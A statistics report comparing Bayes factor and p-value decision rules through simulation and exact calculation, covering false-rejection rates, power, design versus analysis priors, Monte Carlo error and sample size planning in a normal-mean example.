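# Comparing Bayes factor and p-value decision rules by simulation

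## The two decision rules and the errors they can make

Researchers use a statistical hypothesis test to decide from a sample whether an effect exists, for example whether a drug changes the cure rate. Most decide with a p-value, which measures how unusual the data would be if there were no effect. Others use a Bayes factor, which compares the probability of the data under two hypotheses, one with an effect and one without. The two methods can lead to different decisions on the same data, and both sometimes lead to wrong ones. Researchers can't count the wrong decisions with real data because they don't know whether the effect exists. When they simulate the data, they choose in advance whether it exists, so they can count the wrong decisions once they have defined each rule and which of its outcomes are errors.

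### One non-significant result, two readings

In a 1993 trial, physicians compared the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy (an injection that closes off the bleeding vein) in patients with variceal bleeding. They found no statistically significant difference and concluded that the two treatments were equally effective. The trial had 100 patients, although a calculation in its report suggested it needed 1,800. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, pointed out that a trial of this size had only a 5% chance of reaching significance even if a clinically worthwhile difference existed. The 1993 trial's 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

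A non-significant result like this one can mean either that the data are too few or too noisy to tell an effect from no effect, or that they are good evidence of no effect. The octreotide trial clearly fits the first reading, but its investigators reported the second. This mistake can have serious consequences. Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack. Only five were significant on their own, but together they showed a 22% reduction in mortality. The run of non-significant results had long delayed recognition of the treatment's value.

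The second reading is sometimes correct, however. In *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine*, Hoekstra, Monden and colleagues (2018) reanalyzed 43 null results from one year of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. On average, these results gave strong evidence that the treatment had no effect, but the strength of the evidence varied between results, and the p-value did not reliably predict it.

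Researchers rarely distinguish the two readings of a non-significant result in their articles. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, coded the discussion sections of 599 articles from 2009, 2015 and 2021. They estimate that 76% to 85% of psychology articles that discussed a non-significant finding treated it as showing no effect. Only 4% to 8% explicitly raised the possibility that the study had missed a real effect.

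### The hypotheses and the p-value

The null hypothesis, H0, is that the effect is exactly zero. The alternative hypothesis, H1, is that it is not zero.

The p-value is the probability, if H0 is true, of a test statistic at least as extreme as the one observed. For example, p = .05 in a trial comparing a drug with a placebo means that, if the drug did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least this large in 5% of such trials. The calculation assumes only H0, so it requires no assumption about how large a real effect might be, and it does not give the probability that H0 is true.

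### The Bayes factor

Computing a Bayes factor requires a more specific H1 than "the effect is not zero". Tiny and huge effects lead to very different data, so the probability of the data under H1 is undefined until we specify how probable each effect size is. The distribution of effect sizes under H1 used to compute the Bayes factor is called the analysis prior.

With an analysis prior in hand, the researcher takes the likelihood (the probability, or for continuous data the probability density, of the observed data at a given effect size) and averages it over the prior. The result is the marginal likelihood of H1. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that H1 allows just two effect sizes and gives each a probability of one half. If the data have density 0.30 under the first and 0.02 under the second, the marginal likelihood of H1 is 0.16. H0 allows only one effect size, zero, so there is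 nothing to average over. If the density there is 0.08, the Bayes factor in favour of H1 is

BF10 = (marginal likelihood of H1) / (marginal likelihood of H0) = 0.16 / 0.08 = 2.

BF01 is the inverse, here 0.5. Reports use both directions, so the order of the subscripts matters.

The second effect size fitted the data badly and lowered the average. An analysis prior that spreads its probability over many effects far from the data also lowers the average, even when some of the effects it allows fit very well. Schad, Nicenboim and colleagues (2021), in *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors*, stress that this makes a Bayes factor more sensitive to the prior than an ordinary Bayesian estimate of the effect. More data can make the estimate nearly independent of the prior, while the Bayes factor still depends on it.

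What the Bayes factor measures follows from the rules of probability:

posterior odds of H1 against H0 = BF10 × prior odds of H1 against H0.

The prior odds are the probability of H1 divided by the probability of H0 before seeing the data, and the posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. Data with BF10 = 4 multiply the prior odds by four, whatever those odds were. A reader who thought H0 four times as probable as H1 should now consider the two equally probable, and a reader who began at even odds should now consider H1 four times as probable as H0.

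The word "prior" therefore has two meanings, as Dienes (2016) notes in *How Bayes factors change scientific practice*. It can mean the probability of H1 itself or the distribution of effect sizes within H1. Computing a Bayes factor requires the second but not the first.

### The two rules

The p-value rule has two verdicts:

- if p is below .05, reject H0 and decide for H1;
- otherwise, do not reject H0.

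The Bayes factor rule has a threshold k, greater than 1, and three verdicts:

- if BF10 is at least k, decide for H1;
- if BF10 is at most 1/k, decide for H0;
- if BF10 lies between 1/k and k, decide for neither.

The usual choices of k are 3 and 10. A replication that Dienes discusses illustrates the third verdict. In the original experiment, a certain kind of prime raised people's error rate by 4.8 percentage points and slowed them by 37 milliseconds. The replication, which had well over 95% power to detect the difference in errors, found differences of 1.4 points and 0.2 milliseconds, neither of them significant. The p-value rule therefore gives both results the same verdict. The Bayes factors were 0.79 for errors and 0.19 for speed. With k = 3, the first is inconclusive and the second, equivalent to a BF01 of about 5, is a verdict for H0. A p-value cut-off cannot make this distinction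 because it uses only H0.

The thresholds go back to Harold Jeffreys, whose *Theory of Probability* first appeared in 1939. Jeffreys graded evidence against the null in half-powers of ten. BF10 values from 1 to about 3.2 were worth no more than "a bare mention", values from there to 10 were "substantial", values from 10 to about 32 were "strong", values from there to 100 were "very strong", and values above 100 were "decisive". He graded all evidence in favour of the null as "null hypothesis supported"; later writers added grades matching those for evidence against it. Jeffreys also remarked that, at moderate sample sizes, people who use p-values speak of the 5% point much as he would speak of odds of about 3 to 1, and of the 1% point as he would speak of 10 to 1.

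Even so, 3 and 10 are not natural boundaries. Jeffreys thought odds of 3 to 1 "hardly worth mentioning in support of a new discovery", although his "substantial" grade starts there. StatLect's *Jeffreys' scale* compares later versions. Lee and Wagenmakers renamed the band from 3 to 10 "moderate" because they thought "substantial" sounded too decisive. Kass and Raftery called everything from 3 to 20 "positive" and began "strong" at 20, so a Bayes factor of 15 is "strong" on some scales but not on theirs. Schad and colleagues treat all such cut-offs as heuristics, because a reasoned threshold would have to account for the consequences of each kind of mistake.

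### Truth against verdict

In a simulation, the researcher knows whether each data set was generated under H0, with an effect of exactly zero, or with a real effect. The design prior is the size of that real effect, or the distribution from which the simulation draws it. It can differ from the analysis prior. Pawel and Held (2024), in *Closed-Form Power and Sample Size Calculations for Bayes Factors*, note that the analysis prior is often a conventional default, while the design prior should express what the researcher knows about the effect when planning the study.

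Setting truth against verdict gives four cells for the p-value rule.

| Truth | p below .05: decide for H1 | p of .05 or more: do not reject H0 |
|---|---|---|
| H0 (effect zero) | Wrong: counts towards the false-rejection rate | No error |
| Real effect | Correct: counts towards power | Missed effect |

The Bayes factor rule has six.

| Truth | BF10 at least k: decide for H1 | BF10 between 1/k and k: decide for neither | BF10 at most 1/k: decide for H0 |
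|---|---|---|---|
| H0 (effect zero) | Misleading evidence: counts towards the false-rejection rate | Inconclusive | Correct |
| Real effect | Correct: counts towards power | Inconclusive | Misleading evidence |

The false-rejection rate, also known as the type I error rate, is the share of data sets generated under H0 for which the rule leads to a decision for H1. Power is the share of data sets generated with a real effect for which it leads to that decision. Both definitions apply to both rules, so the rules can be compared on these rates.

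Under the Bayes factor rule, misleading evidence is a Bayes factor past a threshold in favour of the hypothesis that did not generate the data. It can occur in either row, and under H0 its rate is the false-rejection rate. An inconclusive result is a Bayes factor between the thresholds. It is not a wrong decision, but the study has used time and money without settling the question.

For the p-value rule, power determines the miss rate, so a rule with 80% power misses 20% of real effects. For the Bayes factor rule, the remaining results can be either inconclusive or misleading, and power alone does not show how often each occurs. *An attempt to replicate action-effect learning and its generalization without stimulus-stimulus learning*, a psychological replication study, reports 10,000 simulated experiments, each with a sample of 30 and a true standardised effect of 0.40. With thresholds of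 3 and 1/3, 50.9% gave evidence for the effect, 44.0% were inconclusive and 5.1% gave misleading evidence against it. With thresholds of 6 and 1/6, the misleading share fell to 0.8%, but power also fell, from 50.9% to 37.5%, and the inconclusive share rose to 61.8%.

### Two rates that are easy to confuse

The false discovery rate is the share of decisions for H1 that are wrong. It depends on how often H0 is true among the questions researchers test, so a false-rejection rate of 5% does not mean that 5% of rejections are false.

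*An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2014) gives an example of 1,000 tests, 100 of which concern real effects. With 80% power, 80 of those 100 are significant. Of the 900 tests without an effect, 5%, or 45, are also significant. So 45 of the 125 rejections are wrong, a false discovery rate of 36%. If half of the 1,000 tests concerned real effects, the same test, with the same power and false-rejection rate, would give 25 wrong rejections out of 425, or about 6%.

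The same arithmetic applies to decisions for H1 under the Bayes factor rule. The false discovery rate from a simulation with equal numbers of data sets from H0 and H1 therefore holds only for fields in which half of all tested effects are real.

Papers use these terms inconsistently. Schad and colleagues write "false discovery rate" for the share of null data sets in which the Bayes factor supports H1, which this report calls the false-rejection rate. In *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)*, Colquhoun (2015) conceded that choosing the term "false discovery rate" might have been a mistake, because statisticians already used it in work on multiple comparisons. It is safest to check whether a reported rate is a share of all data sets without an effect or of all decisions for H1.

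### A simple case to calculate with

One example is simple enough to work out without a computer. A researcher takes n independent observations from a normal distribution with variance 1 and unknown mean d. The hypotheses are

H0: d = 0

H1: d ≠ 0, with a normal analysis prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Because the observations have unit variance, d is an effect in standard deviation units. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) cites a convention for standardised differences in which 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The prior is fairly wide by this convention, with a 42% probability of effects beyond 0.8 in either direction.

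Both rules depend on the data only through n and the statistic z, the square root of n times the sample mean. Under H0, z has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so the two-sided p-value is 2[1 − Φ(|z|)], where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Under H1 there are two sources of variation. For any fixed d, z varies around √n × d with variance 1, and d itself varies according to the prior, which adds a variance of n. Averaged over the prior, z is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 + n. The Bayes factor is the ratio of these two normal densities at the observed z:

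BF10 = (1 + n)^(−1/2) × exp[(z²/2) × n/(n + 1)].

*On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (Robert, 2013) gives the reciprocal of this expression, BF01. In BF10, the first factor is below 1 and shrinks as n grows, because H1 spreads its probability over a wider range of outcomes and so gives less to values of z near zero. The second factor grows as z moves away from zero.

With n = 50 and a sample mean of 0.30, z = √50 × 0.30 = 2.12 and z²/2 = 2.25. The exponent is 2.25 × 50/51 = 2.206, and its exponential is 9.08. Dividing this by √51 = 7.14 gives BF10 = 1.27. The p-value is .034.

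The researcher rejects H0 under the p-value rule but decides for neither hypothesis under the Bayes factor rule with k = 3 or k = 10. Someone who began at even odds would now give H1 a probability of 1.27/2.27, or 56%.

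## How to set up the simulation

The researcher generates thousands of data sets, some under H0 and some with a real effect, and applies both rules to each. Unlike a single data set on which the rules disagree, these results show how often they disagree and which rule is right more often when they do.

### The procedure

For the running example, the steps are:

1. Choose the true hypothesis, H0 or H1.
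2. Choose the true effect d. Under H0 it is zero. Under H1 it comes from the design prior.
3. Draw n observations from a normal distribution with mean d and variance 1.
4. Compute the p-value and BF10 from these same observations.
5. Record both verdicts, together with the true hypothesis, d, p and BF10.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there are M data sets for each hypothesis.
7. Count the verdicts separately for the two hypotheses and divide each count by M.

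In pseudo-code:

```
set the random seed once
n = 50;  k = 3;  M = 10000

for truth in (H0, H1):
    repeat M times:
        if truth is H0:  d = 0
        if truth is H1:  d = value from the design prior
        x  = n draws from Normal(mean = d, sd = 1)
        z  = sqrt(n) * mean(x)
        p  = 2 * (1 - Phi(|z|))
        BF = (1 + n)^(-1/2) * exp((z^2 / 2) * n / (n + 1))
        p_verdict  = "H1" if p < .05, otherwise "not rejected"
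        BF_verdict = "H1" if BF >= k, "H0" if BF <= 1/k,
                     otherwise "neither"
        save truth, d, p, BF, p_verdict, BF_verdict

for each truth: count every pair of verdicts, divide by M
```

This code generates equal numbers of data sets under H0 and H1. A researcher could instead pick the hypothesis at random in each run, using its prior probability, and calculate the false discovery rate directly from the results. Equal numbers are usually more convenient because the researcher can then calculate the false discovery rate for any assumed share of true nulls. Saving p and BF10 as well as the decisions lets the researcher try other thresholds without running a new simulation.

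Small coding errors can ruin a simulation without any visible sign. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (Morris, White and Crowther, 2017) advises setting the random seed once, at the start. A computer's random numbers form a fixed sequence, and the seed determines where the program starts in it. The paper shows that, with four observations per data set, one tempting way of reseeding before each run makes each data set share three values with the next. It also warns that some software takes a standard deviation where textbook notation gives a variance. The running example would not reveal that mistake, because its standard deviation and variance both equal 1.

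The p-value rule helps check the code. Its false-rejection rate in this example is exactly 5%, so a simulated rate of 8% from 10,000 null data sets means something is wrong. The Bayes factor has no such built-in check, and for most realistic models it has no formula. The tutorial *Simulation Studies as a Tool to Understand Bayes Factors* shows how to approximate one in a few lines of code, but such approximations also need to be checked.

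### Which effects to simulate

The most important choice is the design prior in step 2. If every data set under H1 has the same effect, the simulation gives the power at that effect, which is called "conditional power". If the effect is drawn anew from the design prior for each data set, the simulation gives the power averaged over that prior, which is called "predictive power". Both are established terms, and Pawel and Held use them.

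Power at a fixed effect size can differ greatly from power averaged over a distribution of effects. In the running example with n = 50 and k = 3, power under the Bayes factor rule is 35% if the true effect is always 0.3, but 73% if the effects come from the analysis prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Under the p-value rule, the figures are 56% and 78%. The averages are higher because the distribution contains many large effects, which either rule detects almost every time. Power for a small effect can be far below the average. At d = 0.1, it is only 4% under the Bayes factor rule.

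Averaged power also rises slowly with sample size. Increasing n from 50 to 200 raises it from 73% to 85%, but raises power at d = 0.3 from 35% to 93%. Once a sample is large enough to detect the big effects, more observations help detect only the small ones, and a wide prior always includes some effects too small to detect.

Stefan, Gronau and colleagues (2019), in *A tutorial on Bayes Factor Design Analysis using an informed prior*, note that some researchers may find the distinction between design and analysis priors artificial, since both express beliefs about the same effect. They think the distinction is unnecessary when the analysis prior is informed. Their informed prior comes from a replication study in social psychology and concentrates on effects around 0.35. Their examples still use fixed true effects of 0.2, 0.35 and 0.8, which lets them see what happens when the informed prior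 is wrong.

The case for a separate design prior is stronger when the analysis prior is a default centred on zero. Pawel and Held point out that researchers planning a study usually have good reasons to expect a nonzero effect. For the design prior, they suggest either a fixed effect at the smallest value that would matter in practice or, if an earlier study exists, a normal distribution centred on its estimate, with the estimate's standard error as the standard deviation.

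### The objection to fixed effects

In 2016 several bloggers argued about this choice. Lakens (2016), in *Dance of the Bayes factors*, simulated 100,000 experiments with 75 people in each of two groups and a true standardised difference of 0.3, and analysed them with the default Bayesian t-test. The analysis prior in this test is a Cauchy distribution with scale 0.707, a heavy-tailed bell curve that puts half its probability on effects larger than 0.707 in either direction. About 25% of the Bayes factors were below 1/3, about 25% were above 3, and the rest were inconclusive. Lakens complained that researchers were drawing yes-or-no conclusions from Bayes factors without knowing how often they would be wrong. Tim van der Zee published similar simulations that compared the error rates of Bayes factors and p-values.

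Etz, in *A quick comment on recent BF (vs p-value) error control blog posts*, remarked that the simulations in those posts were "not really proper Bayesian simulations". In a comment under another blog post, *For a Type 1 error rate of 5%, accept H1 if BF10* (2016), Etz explained that H1 in the default t-test is a distribution of effects, so a proper simulation should draw the effects from that distribution. The post itself went further and argued that, when the true effect is fixed at 0.3, neither H0 nor H1 is true, because a Cauchy distribution gives no single value a positive probability. This seems too strict, because a prior can also express uncertainty about one fixed effect, and 0.3 is quite plausible under the Cauchy prior.

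Etz's objection does apply when the question is what a Bayes factor of a given size means. Suppose the running example has n = 50 and equal numbers of data sets from H0 and H1. If the effects under H1 come from the analysis prior, then among data sets with BF10 very close to 3, three come from H1 for every one from H0, as the Bayes factor implies. If the effect is always 0.3, the ratio is about 10.6 to 1, and if it is always 0.1, about 2.3 to 1. Neither fixed-effect simulation would show that the Bayes factor is miscalibrated, because both draw data from a different H1 than the one specified in the analysis.

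Lakens, however, was asking what a researcher with 75 people per group can expect if the effect is 0.3. An average over a Cauchy distribution, half of which lies beyond 0.707, doesn't show this. Morris and colleagues, writing about simulation studies in general, recommend against averaging performance over different true parameter values, because a method should perform well at each of them. The fixed-effect simulation is the right one for Lakens's question, and it would be unreasonable to dismiss its 25% rate of misleading evidence just because the rate would be lower under a more favourable mix of effects.

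| Design prior | Question the simulation answers |
|---|---|
| One fixed effect | If the effect is this large, how often does each verdict occur? |
| The analysis prior | If effects vary as H1 assumes, how often is each verdict right? |
| Another distribution | If effects vary as the researcher expects, how often does each verdict occur? |

A comparison of decision rules needs at least the first two rows, preferably with several fixed effects. The dispute does not affect the false-rejection rate, because H0 allows only one effect.

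The same choice matters in the debate about analysing data repeatedly as they come in. Rouder (2014) used simulations in *Optional stopping* to argue that the practice is no problem for Bayesians. In *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians*, de Heide and Grünwald (2017) varied those simulations slightly and found problems when the priors were default or pragmatic.

### How many runs

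A simulated rate is an estimate, and a second simulation with a different seed would give a slightly different one. For a rate r from M runs, the standard error is

√[r(1 − r)/M].

M is the number of data sets in the relevant row, so only null data sets count for the false-rejection rate. Estimating a rate of 5% with a standard error of half a percentage point takes 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.005² = 1,900 null runs. The standard error is largest for rates near 50%, where the same precision takes 10,000 runs. Power is often near 50%, so 10,000 runs per hypothesis is a sensible default when each run takes little compute.

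Many published simulations are smaller. Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 simulation studies from one volume of *Statistics in Medicine* and found that 500 and 1,000 runs were common. Only four studies justified the number, and 93 did not mention the Monte Carlo standard error. With 1,000 runs, the estimated false-rejection rate can easily fall anywhere between 3.6% and 6.4% when the true rate is 5%. Estimates of 4.5% for one rule and 5.5% for another, from separate simulations of that size, would be little evidence that the rules differ.

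Estimating a rare error rate precisely takes more runs. Suppose a strict Bayes factor threshold has a true false-rejection rate of 0.3%. In 1,900 null runs it produces about six false rejections, and the standard error is 0.13 percentage points, over 40% of the rate. If no errors occur, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the estimate is exact. The researcher can instead find an upper limit for the true rate, r. The probability of no errors in M runs is (1 − r)^M, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/M. Zero errors in 1,000 runs are therefore still compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3%.

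### Comparing the rules on the same data sets

Step 4 applies both rules to the same observations. Morris and colleagues recommend this for any comparison of methods, because chance variation in the data then affects all of them in the same way. An unusually lucky set of samples raises the simulated power of both rules, and much of that increase cancels out in the difference between them.

It also means that only the data sets on which the rules disagree contribute to the difference. Let b be the number of data sets for which only the p-value rule leads to a decision for H1, and c the number for which only the Bayes factor rule does. The difference between the two rates is (b − c)/M, and its standard error is

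√[b + c − (b − c)²/M] / M.

For n = 50, k = 3 and a fixed effect of 0.3, the normal distribution gives these expected counts in 10,000 data sets:

| | BF10 at least 3 | BF10 between 1/3 and 3 | BF10 at most 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p below .05 | 3,523 | 2,118 | 0 |
| p of .05 or more | 0 | 2,218 | 2,141 |

Here b is 2,118 and c is zero. The difference in power is 21.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.41. If the researcher had simulated separate data sets for each rule, the standard error would have been 0.69, and they would have needed nearly three times as many runs to match the paired precision.

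The table also shows where the rules disagree. At this sample size, p falls below .05 when |z| exceeds 1.96, and BF10 reaches 3 when |z| reaches 2.50, so the rules differ about H1 only for data sets between those values. The p-value rule is right about all of these data sets when the effect is real and wrong about all of them when H0 is true, so the researcher needs the same table for data sets simulated under H0 before preferring either rule.

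### Planning a study, with and without simulation

Researchers also use this procedure to choose a sample size. Schönbrodt and Wagenmakers named the method in *Bayes factor design analysis* (2018). The researcher simulates many experiments of a given size under H1 and many under H0, then computes their Bayes factors. If too few of them pass the threshold in favor of the true hypothesis, the researcher increases the sample size and simulates again. The method also works for designs in which data collection continues until the Bayes factor reaches a threshold.

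Planning under both hypotheses can change the required sample size considerably. Stefan and colleagues used a one-sided t-test with the default prior and wanted an 80% chance of a Bayes factor above 5 in favor of the true hypothesis. This took 185 people per group if the true effect was 0.35 and 340 if it was zero, so a researcher who wants that chance in either case has to plan for 340. Stefan and colleagues also examined the old rule of thumb of 20 people per group. With the default prior, only 0.6% of null experiments of that size gave a BF01 above 10.

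These simulations can be slow because the computer must calculate a Bayes factor for every data set at every sample size. Stefan and colleagues report that a single simulation can take a day, and they built a web application that looks up results computed in advance.

Simple models don't need simulation, as Etz pointed out about the blog simulations. With 50 people per group, the default Bayes factor reaches 3 when the t statistic is beyond about 2.47 in either direction. When H0 is true, this happens 1.52% of the time, and van der Zee's simulation had given 1.49%. For a true effect of 0.4, Etz calculated that the evidence would be misleading 15.7% of the time, while the simulation had given 16.8%. Rounding could explain most of that gap, because Etz used roughly t = 1 as the cut-off for a Bayes factor of 1/3, and a cut-off of 1.04 would raise the calculated rate by about one percentage point.

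Pawel and Held give general formulas for estimates that are approximately normal. In the running example, BF10 reaches k when |z| reaches

z_k = √[(1 + 1/n) × (ln(1 + n) + 2 ln k)].

Power at a fixed effect d is then

Φ(√n × d − z_k) + Φ(−√n × d − z_k),

and power averaged over the analysis prior is

2Φ(−z_k / √(1 + n)).

For n = 50 and k = 3, z_k is 2.50, and the two formulas give the 35% at d = 0.3 and the 73% on average.

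Pawel and Held checked their method against Bayes factor design analysis with 1,000 simulated data sets per setting. The power curves agreed closely, and the largest Monte Carlo error was 0.016, which matches the standard error formula for a rate of 50%. Their example has a true standardised difference of 0.5, a Bayes factor threshold of 6 and a target power of 95%. With a normal analysis prior, this requires 153 people per group, or 211 if the design prior has a standard deviation of 0.1 to allow for uncertainty about the effect. At those sizes, the chance of supporting a true H0 is only about 20% and 50% respectively, and raising it to 95% would require 6,691 people per group.

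The formulas are fast and have no Monte Carlo error, but they rely on the normal approximation, which can fail in small samples. They also cover only a single planned analysis of one effect. *Bayes Factor Group Sequential Designs* (2026) extends simulation-free calculation to studies with several planned analyses. Researchers still have to simulate for models outside these families. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026), an overview of methods for comparing two versions of a product, describes Bayes factor design analysis as the standard approach and recommends repeating it over a plausible range of effect sizes.

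## Exact error rates in a simple case, and how sample size changes them

At n = 50, the p-value rule had more power than the Bayes factor rule, but that comparison left out the data sets with no effect. In the running example, a normal distribution table gives the exact error rates for those data sets, without a simulation.

### From Bayes factor thresholds to cut-offs on z

The cut-off z_k in the power formula comes from setting BF10 equal to k, taking logarithms and solving for z². The researcher decides for H1 when

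z² ≥ ((n + 1)/n) × (ln(n + 1) + 2 ln k).

The condition for deciding for H0 has 1/k in place of k and the inequality reversed:

z² ≤ ((n + 1)/n) × (ln(n + 1) − 2 ln k).

With n = 100 and k = 3, the researcher decides for H1 if |z| is above 2.62 and for H0 if |z| is below 1.56. Here z is ten times the sample mean, so a mean of 0.27 leads to a decision for H1, a mean of 0.15 to a decision for H0, and a mean of 0.20 to no decision.

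Both Bayes factor cut-offs contain ln(n + 1), so they rise slowly as the sample grows, while the p-value cut-off stays at 1.96. *A New Look at Bayesian Testing* (2026) credits Jeffreys with first observing, in 1935, that a Bayes factor threshold requires a larger standardised statistic in a larger sample. The sample mean needed for H1 still falls, from 0.262 at n = 100 to 0.095 at n = 1,000, because the standard error shrinks much faster than the cut-off rises.

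### How large a sample must be to support H0

The right-hand side of the condition for H0 is negative when n + 1 is less than k². No data can then satisfy it. BF10 is smallest at z = 0, where it equals 1/√(n + 1), so the smallest sample that can support H0 is

n = k² − 1.

Supporting H0 requires at least 8 observations for k = 3 and 99 for k = 10. With 99, the sample mean would have to be exactly zero. For an 80% chance of supporting a true H0, the researcher needs 44 observations with k = 3 and 515 with k = 10.

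Support for H1 has no such limit. With 100 observations, a sample mean of zero gives a BF01 of about 10, while a sample mean of 0.5 gives a BF10 of about 24,000. *Bayesian sample size determination for multi-site replication studies* (2023) states that the Bayes factor generally grows with the square root of the sample size when H0 is true, but exponentially when H1 is true.

Evidence for a true H0 grows slowly here because the analysis prior peaks at zero. Many of the effects it allows are so small that they are hard to distinguish from no effect. *On Bayes factor functions* (2025) explains that this evidence grows faster under a "non-local" prior, whose density falls to zero at an effect of zero. One such prior, the normal moment prior in *Bayes Factor Group Sequential Designs*, can give a BF01 of 10 with only 30 observations if its peaks are at effects of ±0.5. However, the researcher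 then has to assume that a real effect is unlikely to be very small.

### When there is no effect

Under H0, z has a standard normal distribution at every sample size. The table gives the cut-offs for k = 3 and the resulting share of each verdict when H0 is true.

| n | H1 if z is beyond ± | H0 if z is within ± | Decide for H1 | Decide for neither | Decide for H0 | p below .05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
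| 20 | 2.35 | 0.94 | 1.9% | 32.7% | 65.4% | 5% |
| 50 | 2.50 | 1.33 | 1.2% | 17.1% | 81.7% | 5% |
| 100 | 2.62 | 1.56 | 0.9% | 10.9% | 88.2% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 3.02 | 2.17 | 0.25% | 2.7% | 97.0% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 3.38 | 2.65 | 0.07% | 0.7% | 99.2% | 5% |

By design, the p-value rule has the same false-rejection rate with 10,000 observations as with 20. A researcher who collects more data gains power but no extra protection against false rejections. Ruiz-Ruano García and López Puga (2018), in *Deciding on Null Hypotheses using P-values or Bayesian alternatives*, found the same by simulation. They generated 100,000 pairs of samples with no true difference at each of ten sample sizes, from 5 to 1,000 per group. At every size, between 4,897 and 5,093 of the p-values were at or below .05.

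Under the Bayes factor rule, the false-rejection rate falls slightly faster than 1/√n. Increasing the sample size from 100 to 10,000 divides the rate by about 12. When H0 is true, a larger sample also reduces the share of inconclusive results.

Raising the threshold k from 3 to 10 at n = 100 prevents a few false rejections but loses nearly all of the correct decisions for H0. With k = 10, 0.2% of null data sets lead to H1, 8% lead to H0, and 92% lead to neither. A sample of 100 is barely large enough to support H0 at this threshold, so z has to fall within ±0.10 for that decision. With 1,000 observations and the same threshold, 87% of null data sets lead to H0.

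### When the effect is real

For n = 100 and k = 3, the rates with a real effect are:

| Result | True effect d = 0.2 | d drawn from the analysis prior |
|---|---|---|
| p below .05 | 52% | 85% |
| BF10 at least 3 | 27% | 79% |
| BF10 between 1/3 and 3 | 40% | 8% |
| BF10 at most 1/3 | 33% | 12% |

If d is 0.2, the p-value rule leads to H1 almost twice as often as the Bayes factor rule. A researcher who wants 80% power for this effect needs 197 observations under the p-value rule and 339 under the Bayes factor rule. If the effects come from the analysis prior, the rates at which the two rules lead to H1 differ by only about five percentage points (84.5% against 79.4%). The 33% in the bottom row is how often the Bayes factor rule falsely supports H0, which is a serious weakness when effects are small.

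The two rules differ in power only because their cut-offs differ. In this example, BF10 rises and p falls as |z| increases, so both rules rank data sets in the same order. At n = 100, deciding for H1 when BF10 is at least 3 is the same as deciding for H1 when p is at most .0087, so these two cut-offs give the same false rejection rate and the same power.

In *Rejection odds and rejection ratios*, Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2016) divide power by the false-rejection rate to get a "rejection ratio", which is how many times more often a rule leads to H1 when there is an effect than when there is none. They suggest aiming for 16 to 1, the ratio implied by the conventional 80% power and 5% false-rejection rate. For d = 0.2 and n = 100, the ratio is about 10 to 1 under the p-value rule and 31 to 1 under the Bayes factor rule. A decision for H1 is therefore more trustworthy under the Bayes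 factor rule, but the researcher reaches it less often when the effect is real.

### A bound that holds for any prior

The rates above depend on the model and the prior. A more general result limits how often a Bayes factor can mislead in favour of H1:

if H0 is true, the probability that BF10 is at least k is at most 1/k.

The proof is short. Let f0(x) be the density of a possible data set x under H0, and f1(x) its density under H1, averaged over the analysis prior. Let R be the set of all data sets for which BF10 is at least k. Since BF10 is f1(x)/f0(x), every data set in R satisfies

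f0(x) ≤ f1(x)/k.

Integrating both sides over R turns the densities into probabilities:

P(BF10 ≥ k under H0) ≤ (1/k) × P(BF10 ≥ k under H1).

The probability on the right-hand side is at most 1, so the left-hand side is at most 1/k. For discrete data, the proof uses sums in place of integrals.

The line before the last step is a sharper bound, which implies that the rejection ratio is at least k if power is averaged over the analysis prior. If half of the tested effects are real and follow that prior, the false discovery rate is therefore at most 1/(1 + k), or 25% for k = 3.

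Both bounds are very loose in the running example. At n = 100 and k = 3, BF10 reaches 3 in 79.4% of data sets under H1, so the sharper bound on the false-rejection rate is 26.5%, but the actual rate is 0.87%. The bound would be exact only if every data set in R had a Bayes factor of exactly 3, and most data sets in R generated under H1 have a far larger one. Across all sample sizes, the highest false-rejection rate for k = 3 is 2.9%, at n = 4. The bound is also loose when H1 allows only one effect size. For that case, *Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2017) gives a large-sample maximum rate of Φ(−√(2 ln k)), which is 2.1% for k = 8, compared with the 1/k bound of 12.5%.

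A researcher could use the bound to guarantee a false-rejection rate of at most 5% by setting k = 20. But at n = 100 the actual rate would be about 0.1%, and power for d = 0.2 would fall to 10%.

*A Bayes Factor Framework for Unified Parameter Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* (2024) points out that the bound holds for any prior under H1, and that it holds even if the researcher checks the data repeatedly and stops once the evidence against H0 is strong enough. But if H0 leaves another parameter open, such as an unknown variance, the bound generally holds only on average over the prior for that parameter. If the statistical model is wrong, the bound may not hold at all.

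The same argument with the hypotheses exchanged gives a mirror bound on misleading evidence for H0:

P(BF10 ≤ 1/k under H1) ≤ (1/k) × P(BF10 ≤ 1/k under H0) ≤ 1/k.

At n = 100 and k = 3, the left-hand side is 12.4% and the middle term is 29.4%. But "under H1" here means averaged over the analysis prior, so the bound need not hold at a particular effect size. If the true effect is 0.1, BF10 is 1/3 or lower in 71% of data sets, more than twice the bound of 1/3. The false-rejection bound doesn't have this problem in the running example, because H0 allows only one effect size.

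### One p-value, opposite Bayes factors

Since the Bayes factor cut-offs rise with n and the p-value cut-off does not, a fixed p-value corresponds to different Bayes factors at different sample sizes. For p = .05, they are:

| n | Sample mean | BF10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 0.196 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.07 |

With 10 observations, the result slightly favours H1. From 42 observations on, it favours H0, and with 10,000 it favours H0 by almost 15 to 1. A larger sample needs a smaller mean to produce the same p-value. With 10,000 observations, a mean of 0.020 is 1.96 standard errors from zero, but very far from most of the effects that the analysis prior allows, so H1 as a whole predicts it badly.

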